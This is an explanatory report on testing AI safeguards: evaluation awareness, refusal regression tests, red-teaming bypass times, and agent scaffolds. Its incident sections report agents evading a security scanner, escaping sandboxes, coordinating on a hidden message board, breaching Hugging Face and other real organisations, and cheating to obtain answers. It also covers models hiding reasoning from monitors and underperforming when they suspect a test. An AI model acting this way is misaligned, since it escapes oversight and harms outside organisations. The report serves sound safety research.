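### When a model suspects a test

A model can't hide a skill selectively unless it can tell when it is being tested, and recent models often consider whether they are. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

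A model can suspect it is being tested without behaving differently. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the more relevant figure is the 43% of Anthropic's automated audit conversations in which signs inside Mythos 5.2 linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction.

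Testers can run the same task with and without a hint that it is a test, then compare the results. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task measured behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work, which peralice calls very tentative, measures behaviour rather than capability. The same comparison could reveal hidden ability if a model scored higher without the hint. But if the model already suspects a test in nearly every run, the two scores could match even though both understate its ability.

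Reading the model's reasoning has helped so far. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that when models underperformed because the context suggested an evaluation, they nearly always said so in their reasoning. Jang and colleagues found that leading models could reason openly about holding back during training if they knew enough about how the training worked, but were less inclined to act on that reasoning.

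AISI's December results suggest that models' written reasoning is becoming a less dependable source of evidence. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. A model that can do that much unwritten reasoning might also decide to underperform without showing it in its written reasoning. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often models leave things out on their own.

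## How can a developer tell that a safeguard has stopped working?

Users soon complain when a safeguard blocks too much, but hardly anyone complains when it stops blocking, because to most people the product just seems a little more helpful. Developers therefore have to check for this failure themselves. The main checks are repeated refusal tests, an inventory of the routes by which people reach a model, test requests planted in live systems, review of stored logs, bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report a bypass) and outside red-teaming. The table shows which checks would catch each of the main kinds of failure.

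| What went wrong | Check most likely to reveal it | Check likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Training or compression weakened the model's refusals | Refusal tests with the filters off | Tests of the whole system |
| Nobody connected a classifier to one route | Inventory, planted requests | Accuracy tests of the classifier |
| A classifier crashed after launch | Planted requests | Tests before release |
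| A working classifier misjudges a type of request | Refusal tests with the filters on, log review | Inventory |
| Someone found a new bypass | Bug bounty, outside red-teaming | Repeats of old tests |
| A user spread a harmful project over many requests | Log review | Tests that send one request at a time |

### Repeating the tests on every version

In a regression test, a developer sends each new version of a system the same requests the previous version received and compares the results. Most are requests the system should block, but some are harmless and included to catch a rise in false alarms. A system counts as a new version if its model has been retrained, fine-tuned or compressed, or if it has a new classifier or threshold.

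The coverage of the tests matters more than their number. Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4, which were trained without the data on harmful system prompts, would probably have passed thousands of tests that put the harmful request in the user's message, but a handful of tests with harmful system prompts would have revealed the failure.

A developer also needs to run the tests with the surrounding filters both on and off. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, a classifier blocks 98% of them, and the two fail independently. Harmful answers then get through 0.02% of the time (1% × 2%). If compression cuts the refusal rate to 60%, that rate rises only to 0.8% (40% × 2%), and a test of 100 harmful requests has a 45% chance of finding no failures. Without the classifier, the same 100 requests would produce about 40 harmful answers.

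OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both kinds of test. With the filters off, the model refused 97.3% of a fixed set of attack prompts about high-risk biology. The 95% confidence interval runs from 95.6% to 98.7%, which implies roughly 400 prompts. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8%, but this comparison exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts to get past earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce Astra's training data. With the safeguards on, OpenAI replayed bypasses from earlier testing and found no material regressions.

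### What a clean result proves

Suppose a new version gets through 3,000 harmful requests without a single failure. If the requests are independent, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%), by the same reasoning as for a model that fails 100 attempts at a task. For any large number of requests,

upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of requests

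If a model gives no harmful answers to 300 harmful test requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.01% takes 30,000 requests with no harmful answers. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 harmful answers to a million harmful requests.

Independence is hard to achieve. Testers who write 30 requests and reword each one 100 times have 3,000 prompts. But if all the rewordings of a request tend to succeed or fail together, the test provides little more evidence than 30 independent requests would, and the limit is nearly 10%.

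The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. An attacker looks at what the system blocked, changes the wording and tries again, and needs to succeed only once. Even if a safeguard blocks every request in a random test, the developer has learned very little about whether it would stop that attacker.

Repeated attempts can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success, even without much skill. Bengio and colleagues report that prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, succeeds about half the time when attackers get ten tries. If the tries were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time, so a developer who tried each attack once could report 93% protection for the same system. For this reason, one of OpenAI's tests of Astra lets an attacker adapt over several turns and counts the defence as successful only if the model avoids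 giving unsafe help in every attempt.

### Finding the routes that nobody checked

An inventory lists every route to a model, such as apps, developer connections, partner clouds and internal tools. For each route, it records the model version, the safeguards that should run and the evidence that they do. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) commits the company to keeping an inventory of its deployed models and testing whether the safeguards perform consistently across its products. The eleven-month gap on its human feedback platforms began the same month. The commitment evidently didn't prevent it, perhaps because Anthropic didn't think of those platforms as products.

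A more reliable inventory might start from the computers that run the model. Engineers could compare the number of requests answered on each route with the number of classifier scores recorded there. On the feedback platforms, they would have found an average of about 400,000 requests a day and no scores.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which the evaluation group METR published in October 2026, describes another coverage gap. OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began.

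Some gaps are deliberate, and an inventory can include those too. OpenAI runs a monitor that looks for signs that Astra is acting outside its user's instructions, but doesn't apply it on one developer interface, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. On another interface, some requests carry no lasting conversation identifier. The monitor can still flag them, but it can't link them to each other or pause the conversation.

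### Planting requests in a live system

A developer can keep an inventory of the safeguards that should be running and send test requests to check that they are. The developer uses an ordinary customer account to send a request that a classifier should block, then checks that the system blocked it, logged it and alerted someone. A harmless phrase that the classifier has been trained to block is enough to test whether the classifier is connected, but not how well it recognizes harmful requests.

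If a developer sends one planted request through every route each hour, it should detect a complete outage within about an hour. Partial faults take longer to find. When 5% of servers are running without the classifier, each planted request has a 5% chance of reaching one of them, so a 95% chance of finding the fault requires 59 requests, or about two and a half days (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). The planted requests also have to travel exactly as a customer's would. If they are marked as internal traffic, the software may treat them differently, and the developer would be testing a path that no customer uses.

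Anthropic said in its 2025 report that it planned to run its monitoring on its bug bounty systems, where it knows people are attacking the safeguards, and to measure how many of those attackers the monitoring identifies.

Engineers can reduce the damage from an outage by making the system return an error whenever a classifier doesn't respond. In the same report, Anthropic rates a period when the system instead answers harmful requests during an outage as similar to, but worse than, one when a universal bypass is available. It expected such periods to be rare.

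### Reading the logs

Once somebody has noticed a problem, developers can review logs to find out what else went wrong. When an alert went off during the hacking tests in which Mythos 5 affected real organisations, the UK AI Security Institute stopped all its evaluation runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Staff then checked 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading. They found 19 actions that went beyond the limits of the tests, two of them by another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

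Reviewers can't read millions of conversations, and if one in 10,000 is harmful, they would have to read about 30,000 at random for a 95% chance of seeing one. Developers therefore use classifiers to choose which conversations people read. These classifiers can be larger and slower than the ones that block requests, because no user is waiting for an answer. But if both are trained similarly, they may miss the same requests, and then the log review adds little. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers and its offline checks so that their mistakes are less alike.

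### Paying outsiders to look

Bug bounties extend the search to people the developer doesn't employ. In 2025, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal bypass of its weapons safeguards. It calculated that the top reward would pay $520 an hour to a skilled person who needed 50 hours. It also planned to watch black markets for bypasses, since people have less reason to report one if they can sell it for more. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5, it opened a programme for reporting bypasses of its safeguards against hacking and said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

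Public contests produce far more attempts. In one that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK institute, people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 harmful behaviours. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. That rate depends not only on the models but also on who took part and how often they reused an attack that had worked.

A bounty that pays only for universal bypasses gives people no reason to report that a plainly harmful request got through on one route. In its 2025 report, however, Anthropic says it recognises bypasses caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

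A report of a bypass is most useful if the developer can act on it quickly. One Anthropic method took 30 to 40 minutes to train a new classifier on variations of a reported bypass and another hour or two to test it, though deployment could take days. In one trial, the method cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. It also raised the false alarm rate on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, so a developer has to repeat the tests on harmless requests after each repair.

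### How long it takes experts to break a safeguard

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its own experts need to defeat them. The experts pose as attackers and look for a universal bypass that gets answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. They found one in every system they tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025.

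The experts took ten minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness in one system's biology safeguards. For another system, released six months later, they had to develop a new method, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute doesn't name the systems, so the difference may reflect how much effort each company put into its safeguards as well as progress over the six months.

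Davies (2025), the same institute's red-team leader, gave similar figures in *State of Jailbreaks*, reporting that bypasses took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A system's result on biology is therefore a poor guide to its other safeguards. Greater general ability doesn't guarantee better protection. Across the models the institute compared, ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack.

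The figures from 2026 are about hacking. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. According to the security company Penligent, the institute also found universal hacking bypasses in every round of testing before the release of GPT-5.6, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the bypasses it knew about, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. These times and the earlier ones don't show a trend, because the subject changed and the testers had gained experience.

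The institute adds that whether a model answers may not indicate the real risk, since the answer could be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

### Hours of testing without a finding

If testers find weaknesses at a steady rate, the calculation for requests also applies to hours of testing. When they find nothing in 1,000 hours, a developer can be 95% confident that similar testers would need more than about 333 hours on average to find a weakness. By this reasoning, the 1,000 hours of outside testing before Fable 5's launch were good evidence that a universal bypass would take a long time to find, yet the UK institute soon made progress towards one. Its experts probably achieved much more per hour than the average bounty hunter.

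How testers divide their hours also matters. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an earlier set of classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four did so on all eight. Those four needed 50 hours on average, and none took less than about 33. A thousand hours of testing might therefore find no universal bypass if 100 people work ten hours each, but might well find one if 20 people work 50 hours each.

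Average discovery times can also mislead, because they count only the testers who succeeded. In their study of Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues report that the four universal bypasses of the older design took an average of 27 hours to find, based on the testers' own estimates. Suppose ten people test a system, and one succeeds after 30 hours while the other nine give up after 50 hours each. The average discovery time is 30 hours, but the group worked 480 hours to find one bypass.

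The testers' access can make the task easier or harder than it would be for a real attacker. In Anthropic's challenge, people got feedback on their progress from an automatic grader, and they needed at least 40 rounds of it on the sixth question. A real attacker wouldn't have that help. OpenAI gave four private red-teaming companies a test version of Astra that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. They found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover how much forbidden behaviour a bypass unlocks and how much of the model's ability it preserves.

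OpenAI's own automated search did find new bypasses that produced help with exploits, and the company then added fixes. The search could use the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, and one part of it used about 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The companies' clean result is still evidence that a bypass would be hard to find from outside, but not that none existed. It also applies only to the version they tested.

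### Errors in the grading

Nobody has time to read thousands of answers for every new version, so developers usually have an AI model judge whether each one is harmful. Its mistakes affect the result:

measured failure rate = true rate × share of harmful answers it recognises + (1 − true rate) × share of harmless answers it wrongly flags

Suppose 1% of answers are harmful, and the grader flags 80% of those but also wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers. The measured harmful rate is 2.8%. If a repair then removes every harmful answer, the measured rate falls only to 2%. When a grader misses harmful answers, a test with no recorded failures is also weaker evidence that the harmful rate is low. If the grader flags only half of the harmful answers, 3,000 requests without a recorded failure give an upper limit on the harmful rate of 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

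The pass mark can be as important as the grader. In Anthropic's challenge, an answer counted as harmful if it contained enough of the details that a helpful-only model often gave. The pass mark was 42% of the helpful-only model's average score for one question and 91% for another, so an answer could count as harmful with less than half the usual detail on the first question but needed nearly all of it on the second.

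Two evaluations of GPT-6 Astra's biology safeguards show how far results can differ. OpenAI tested the model with no safeguards beyond its own refusals, and rated 99.8% of its responses to severe requests and 97.0% of its responses to dual-use requests as safe. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a safeguarded configuration, which refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse. Any extra safeguards should have raised SecureBio's figure, but it was at least 14 percentage points lower than both of OpenAI's.

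Some of the 14-point gap may come from disagreement about what counts as a success. OpenAI accepts any response that its policies allow, while SecureBio looks for a block or a reply with no real substance. But the two also used different requests, so the gap isn't either grader's error rate. To measure how much the graders disagree, both would have to judge the same answers, with experts deciding the cases where they differ. Kadadekar's study of compressed models did part of this by using a second AI judge.

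Test software can also contain ordinary bugs. OpenAI found that the public grader for one hacking benchmark couldn't reliably identify which flaw a model's code had triggered, so it added an AI agent to check this. It also corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the test.

### When a test changes what happens next

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back with them. A test of refusals or classifier coverage wouldn't have found either problem, since both concern how the model behaves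 on tasks it is allowed to do.

OpenAI had acted on a test of capability the month before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the original Astra after internal evaluations. The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 with stronger safeguards, having by then concluded that the model did reach the critical level.

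OpenAI's *path to astra* describes how OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. During the pause, OpenAI isolated its training systems better and expanded their monitoring. It held back some larger runs for longer, and restarted one of them on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

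## Do safeguards that work in conversation hold when the model acts as an agent?

Most refusal tests send a model one request and grade one reply. An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a store of files. A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and feeds the results back to it. A model can refuse a request in conversation and then carry it out inside a scaffold, even though its weights are the same. How often this happens varies widely between scaffolds, and researchers haven't yet isolated the cause.

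### What changes with tools and a long task

In conversation, a model usually sees a harmful request whole and decides once how to respond. An agent chooses its own steps, so it may cause harm through a series of actions that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which an agent tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked the agent, it disguised its next attempt so that the scanner would not catch it.

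An agent also reads a lot of text that its user didn't write, some of which contains instructions. In another case, OpenAI told a model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model instead followed a public benchmark's instructions to post them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Its sandbox should have prevented this, but after an hour the model found a weakness and got out. Earlier models had given up at that point. Training for long tasks rewards a model for finishing, which can work against refusal training that rewards it for stopping. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs.

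Long tasks are a problem even without these effects. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something unacceptable at each step, independent of the other steps. It would pass nearly any test of single steps, but over a 2,000-step task it would have an 18% chance of at least one such action (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰).

OpenAI paused internal access to the model, trained it to keep track of its instructions, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, though it gives no catch rate. It judged the actions they missed to be minor.

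*Internal Safety Collapse* (2026) reports that leading models can also produce harmful content in the course of a task that otherwise looks legitimate.

### Search access and refusals

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, compared how often five models refused requests in conversation and when they could search Wikipedia or the web. On SafeArena, a collection of harmful tasks for web agents, the models refused 75% to 90% of requests in conversation, but only 47% to 72% with web search. Mistral-7B had the lowest rate with web search, at 47%. A version of Mistral-7B deliberately modified to remove its refusals still refused 46% without search, so web search reduced refusals almost as much as that modification did.

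Search makes the model less safe, but most of the evidence suggests that this isn't because the model finds harmful material and repeats it. For a Llama model with 3 billion weights, retrieving a single Wikipedia document caused most of the drop in refusals, and several rounds of searching with ten documents each lowered refusals only slightly further. A search method that found the right documents about three times as often didn't make the agent any less safe.

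Yu and colleagues suspect that a scaffold's instructions to search, fetch and summarise lead the model to treat a harmful request as a task to complete. In one example, the Llama model refused to answer a question about self-harm when asked in conversation, but with web access it found and summarised pages about scarification, a form of body art. Running the same scaffold with searches that always return nothing would help test this explanation, because the model would get the same instructions but no retrieved text.

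The drop in refusals overstates the increase in harm. On another benchmark, XSTest, giving the Llama model search access lowered its refusal rate from 98% to between 86% and 88%, but its average safety score fell only from 4.96 to between 4.81 and 4.88 out of 5. Many of the extra answers were presumably harmless, like the one about body art.

Yu and colleagues also tried telling the agents to consider ethics before searching and again before answering. With one web agent, this raised the Llama model's refusal rate on SafeArena from 61% to 82%, the same as in conversation. With another, Mistral-7B's rate barely changed, from 57% to 55%. The paper calls such instructions a limited remedy, which is fair on average, but for some combinations of model and scaffold they seem to be enough to restore the refusal rate seen in conversation.

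Most of these models were small, and the gap was smaller in larger ones. With Wikipedia access, the smallest Gemma model's refusal rate on SafeArena fell by 58 percentage points, while the rate for the largest, with 27 billion parameters, fell by 21.

### Scaffolds for scientific work

Newer and stronger models can also refuse less often inside a scaffold. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, put four GPT models into five scaffolds built for chemistry and biology research. They tested 50 requests that asked for a chemical compound to be made more harmful, and sent each one three times. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer without any attempt to bypass the safeguards.

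| System | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

Each request is worth two percentage points, so many of the differences amount to only one or two requests. The large increases in harmful answers occurred with DrugAgent, and with ChemToolAgent and Biomni on the oldest model. DrugAgent cut GPT-5.2's score on a set of difficult science questions from 62% to 28%, so some of its harmful answers may have been chemically wrong. GPT-5.5 judged the answers, and no chemist checked them. STELLA raised GPT-5.2's science score to 76% without increasing harmful answers, which suggests that a scaffold can make a model more useful without weakening its safeguards.

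GPT-6-Luna looks safe in every scaffold, even though it didn't refuse consistently. It explicitly refused only 46% of the requests on its own and about 9% inside DrugAgent. The study doesn't establish what the other answers contained. Lee and colleagues warn that if an answer is harmless because of technical mistakes, that protection is unlikely to last as models improve.

The researchers also ran an automated attack that adapts to the model's replies. It succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 alone, and on 38% to 60% once the model was inside a scaffold. This gap probably exaggerates the effect of the scaffolds, because the 2% understates how vulnerable GPT-5.5 already was. Against the model alone, the attack did no better than sending the requests unchanged, while two simple rewordings succeeded on 20% and 26%. Inside the scaffolds, the same rewordings succeeded on 16% to 52%.

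Switching off tools made little difference. Under the automated attack, GPT-5.5's rate of harmful answers rose from 56% to 60% in Biomni when its tools were off, and fell from 54% to 52% in STELLA when its external tools were off. Like the Wikipedia search results, this suggests that the instructions and the way a scaffold presents the task matter more than the tools. Lee and colleagues are more cautious about this conclusion, because removing one part of a scaffold often changes how the rest works.

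### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has since published a technical report on the incident. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must turn a software flaw into a working exploit. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may have been impossible.

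The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could fetch software through a package service inside OpenAI's network. Agents in earlier training runs had already misused this service, first to leave notes for each other and later to reach the internet. The service crashed under the load on July 4. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on July 7, and by the next day agents had found another way to the internet and built a new message board. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board between July 7 and 13. Of the tasks they discussed on it, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

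The agents guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions. They got in by exploiting previously unknown flaws in its systems and using login credentials that its users had left exposed on the internet. Over the following days, they ran their own code on dozens of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents had already cheated to get the secret text that counts as a correct answer. They kept going because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

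Messages from other agents also led some agents to go ahead after first refusing. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the task didn't cover attacks on outside systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents read the board, called the activity unethical and stayed out of it. A test that sends one request at a time can't distinguish the agents that later continued from those that stayed out, since both declined at first.

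### Which safeguards were off and which failed

To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI turned off the classifiers that block hacking requests in its products. It also ran the agents without the system prompts and automatic review of risky actions that customers get.

OpenAI had monitors that read agents' written reasoning. Before the incident, it used them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI doesn't describe the omission as deliberate, and it looks like a coverage gap. The sandbox was running but had flaws that nobody knew about.

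The response to early warnings also failed. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service in the same way, and they decided they didn't need to stop it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later.

| Safeguard | During the tests | What OpenAI changed |
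|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for hacking requests | Deliberately off | Still off in capability tests, but with stronger isolation |
| Product instructions and automatic review | Not in use | Workloads restart only under rules on prompts, monitoring and review |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Not running on these tests | Required for all tool-using reinforcement learning and tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
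| Sandbox | Running, but agents broke out | No access to the package service, tighter limits on network traffic |
| Response to alerts | Early warnings didn't lead to a lasting stop | Automatic paging, and for the most severe alerts a pause if staff can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |

OpenAI later tested the models on ExploitGym with the scaffold and system prompt from its products. In preliminary experiments, their tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's report credits this to ChatGPT's scaffold in one passage and to the scaffold of Codex, its coding agent, in another. The result is the opposite of DrugAgent's and shows that a scaffold can strengthen a model's restraint as well as weaken it. OpenAI's product instructions explicitly encourage the model to stay within bounds.

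OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI had already used what it knew about the incident to improve its monitors. Despite these changes, OpenAI disclosed another escape in late September and paused training for a second time, according to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026).

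### A misconfigured test at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, where it found a fault in the strict sense. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The models broke into the real systems of three organisations. As at OpenAI, Anthropic had deliberately left out its classifiers and usual monitoring. Unlike helpful-only models, however, these models still had their safety training.

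That training was of limited use because the assigned task was to break into a target. A model could avoid harm only if it noticed that the target was real and stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and continued. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it, while the model kept describing its environment as a simulation. An internal research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.

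Anthropic at first considered these incidents more an operational failure than a model failure. It later revised that view and disclosed a fourth incident, from January. A longer analysis found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When Anthropic recreated a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

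Proper isolation from the internet would probably have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic also found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But a new monitor that reads the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. OpenAI now relies heavily on the same kind of monitoring, which could fail in the same way.

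US Representative Casar's office objected in a letter to Anthropic that nobody outside the company could verify its claims about its product safeguards while it withheld the logs. Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run and agreed to give the evaluation group METR wide-ranging access to others, which should allow at least one independent check.

### Internal use without the public's safeguards

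Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters at a September briefing that laboratories often run their models internally before deploying safeguards. Chan called this "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", according to Gioino, but didn't name a case. He presented no survey, so his remarks can't show how common the practice is.

OpenAI acknowledges that its research workloads often lack the safeguards it uses for customers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions new controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which implies that this was possible before.

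Both companies reply that capability tests need models without the usual safeguards, because blocked tasks would hide what a model can do. This is a good reason to turn off anything that blocks requests, but not to turn off monitoring. A monitor that only reads the run and alerts people has little effect on the score, unless the model behaves differently because it knows about the monitor. The companies' argument also doesn't apply to training runs or everyday internal work, where nobody is trying to measure the model's maximum ability. OpenAI's new rules require monitoring while leaving the classifiers off during capability tests.

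Meanwhile, the public safeguards hindered the defence. Schneier's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* recounts that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the companies' limits on cybersecurity work blocked the analysis. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, instead.

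## Does a dangerous capability belong to the model or to the system around it?

The software around a model can change how often the model refuses harmful requests. If the software also changes what the model can do, a model that looks weak in tests could become dangerous when somebody writes better software for it, and a rating of the model alone would soon be wrong. If the software has little effect on what the model can do, governments and developers can concentrate on the models and worry less about the many products built on them.

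### Where the danger might lie

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model could avoid helping with phishing only by refusing to write emails at all. The text of a phishing email is ordinary. It mentions a deadline and asks someone to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about biology, where most of an attacker's questions would be ordinary laboratory questions, and about disinformation, where true but misleading stories can do more damage than false ones.

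This argument applies even when no safeguard fails. A model with perfect refusals would still write the email, because nothing in the request is harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some protections work best in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, so developers have to decide case by case.

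On the opposing view, a sufficiently capable model makes most of the surrounding system unnecessary. OpenAI's definition of its "critical" hacking level comes close to this view. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, which leaves little for people to contribute. A scaffold, the software around a model, is also much easier to produce than the model itself. Someone with a strong model can write a scaffold in days, or ask the model to write it, whereas only a few companies can afford to train such a model.

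The two sides are partly answering different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether an output will cause harm, while OpenAI's definition concerns what a model can produce. Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example applies more to a model that writes a single email than to an agent that carries out a whole attack. The agent sees the target, the tools and the stolen files, so it has much more of the context it would need to refuse, though it still can't tell whether its user has the target's permission.

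### The same tests with different models

The clearest evidence for the model's importance comes from Zero Energy, a network the UK's AI Security Institute built to imitate a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike the institute's earlier test networks, it has no weak route planted for models to find. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the network took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security company SpecterOps and a design review by the National Cyber Security Centre.

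AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Of the two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. Eleven successes in 11 runs are still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76% (0.76¹¹ ≈ 5%), but not with a rate near Sol's.

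The conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off their hacking safeguards, so the results don't show what the public can do with them. The network had automated security controls but no defenders watching for an intruder. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had no login details but effectively started with a foothold in the network. On the other hand, they had no internet access, and they had fewer ways in because the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

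These conditions make the break-ins weaker evidence of what would happen in real attacks. They explain Sol's failure only if the other two models had advantages that Sol lacked. AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so the test shows a large difference between the models but doesn't show that Sol could never do the task.

The two Astra models also depended less on tools other people had made. AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, behavior it hadn't seen before on its test networks. This is good evidence that a strong model can supply part of its own scaffold.

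Even here, the success rate depended on the budget. Both models solved the network whenever they had enough time, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If a tester had stopped every run at $200, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded at least half the time and GPT-6 Astra less than half.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports higher success rates for GPT-6 Astra than for Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. On a separate set of complete attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

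A model can improve this way without getting a new name. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested a later checkpoint (saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview. In three of ten attempts, it completed Cooling Tower, an industrial control simulation that no model had completed before.

### The same model with more computing

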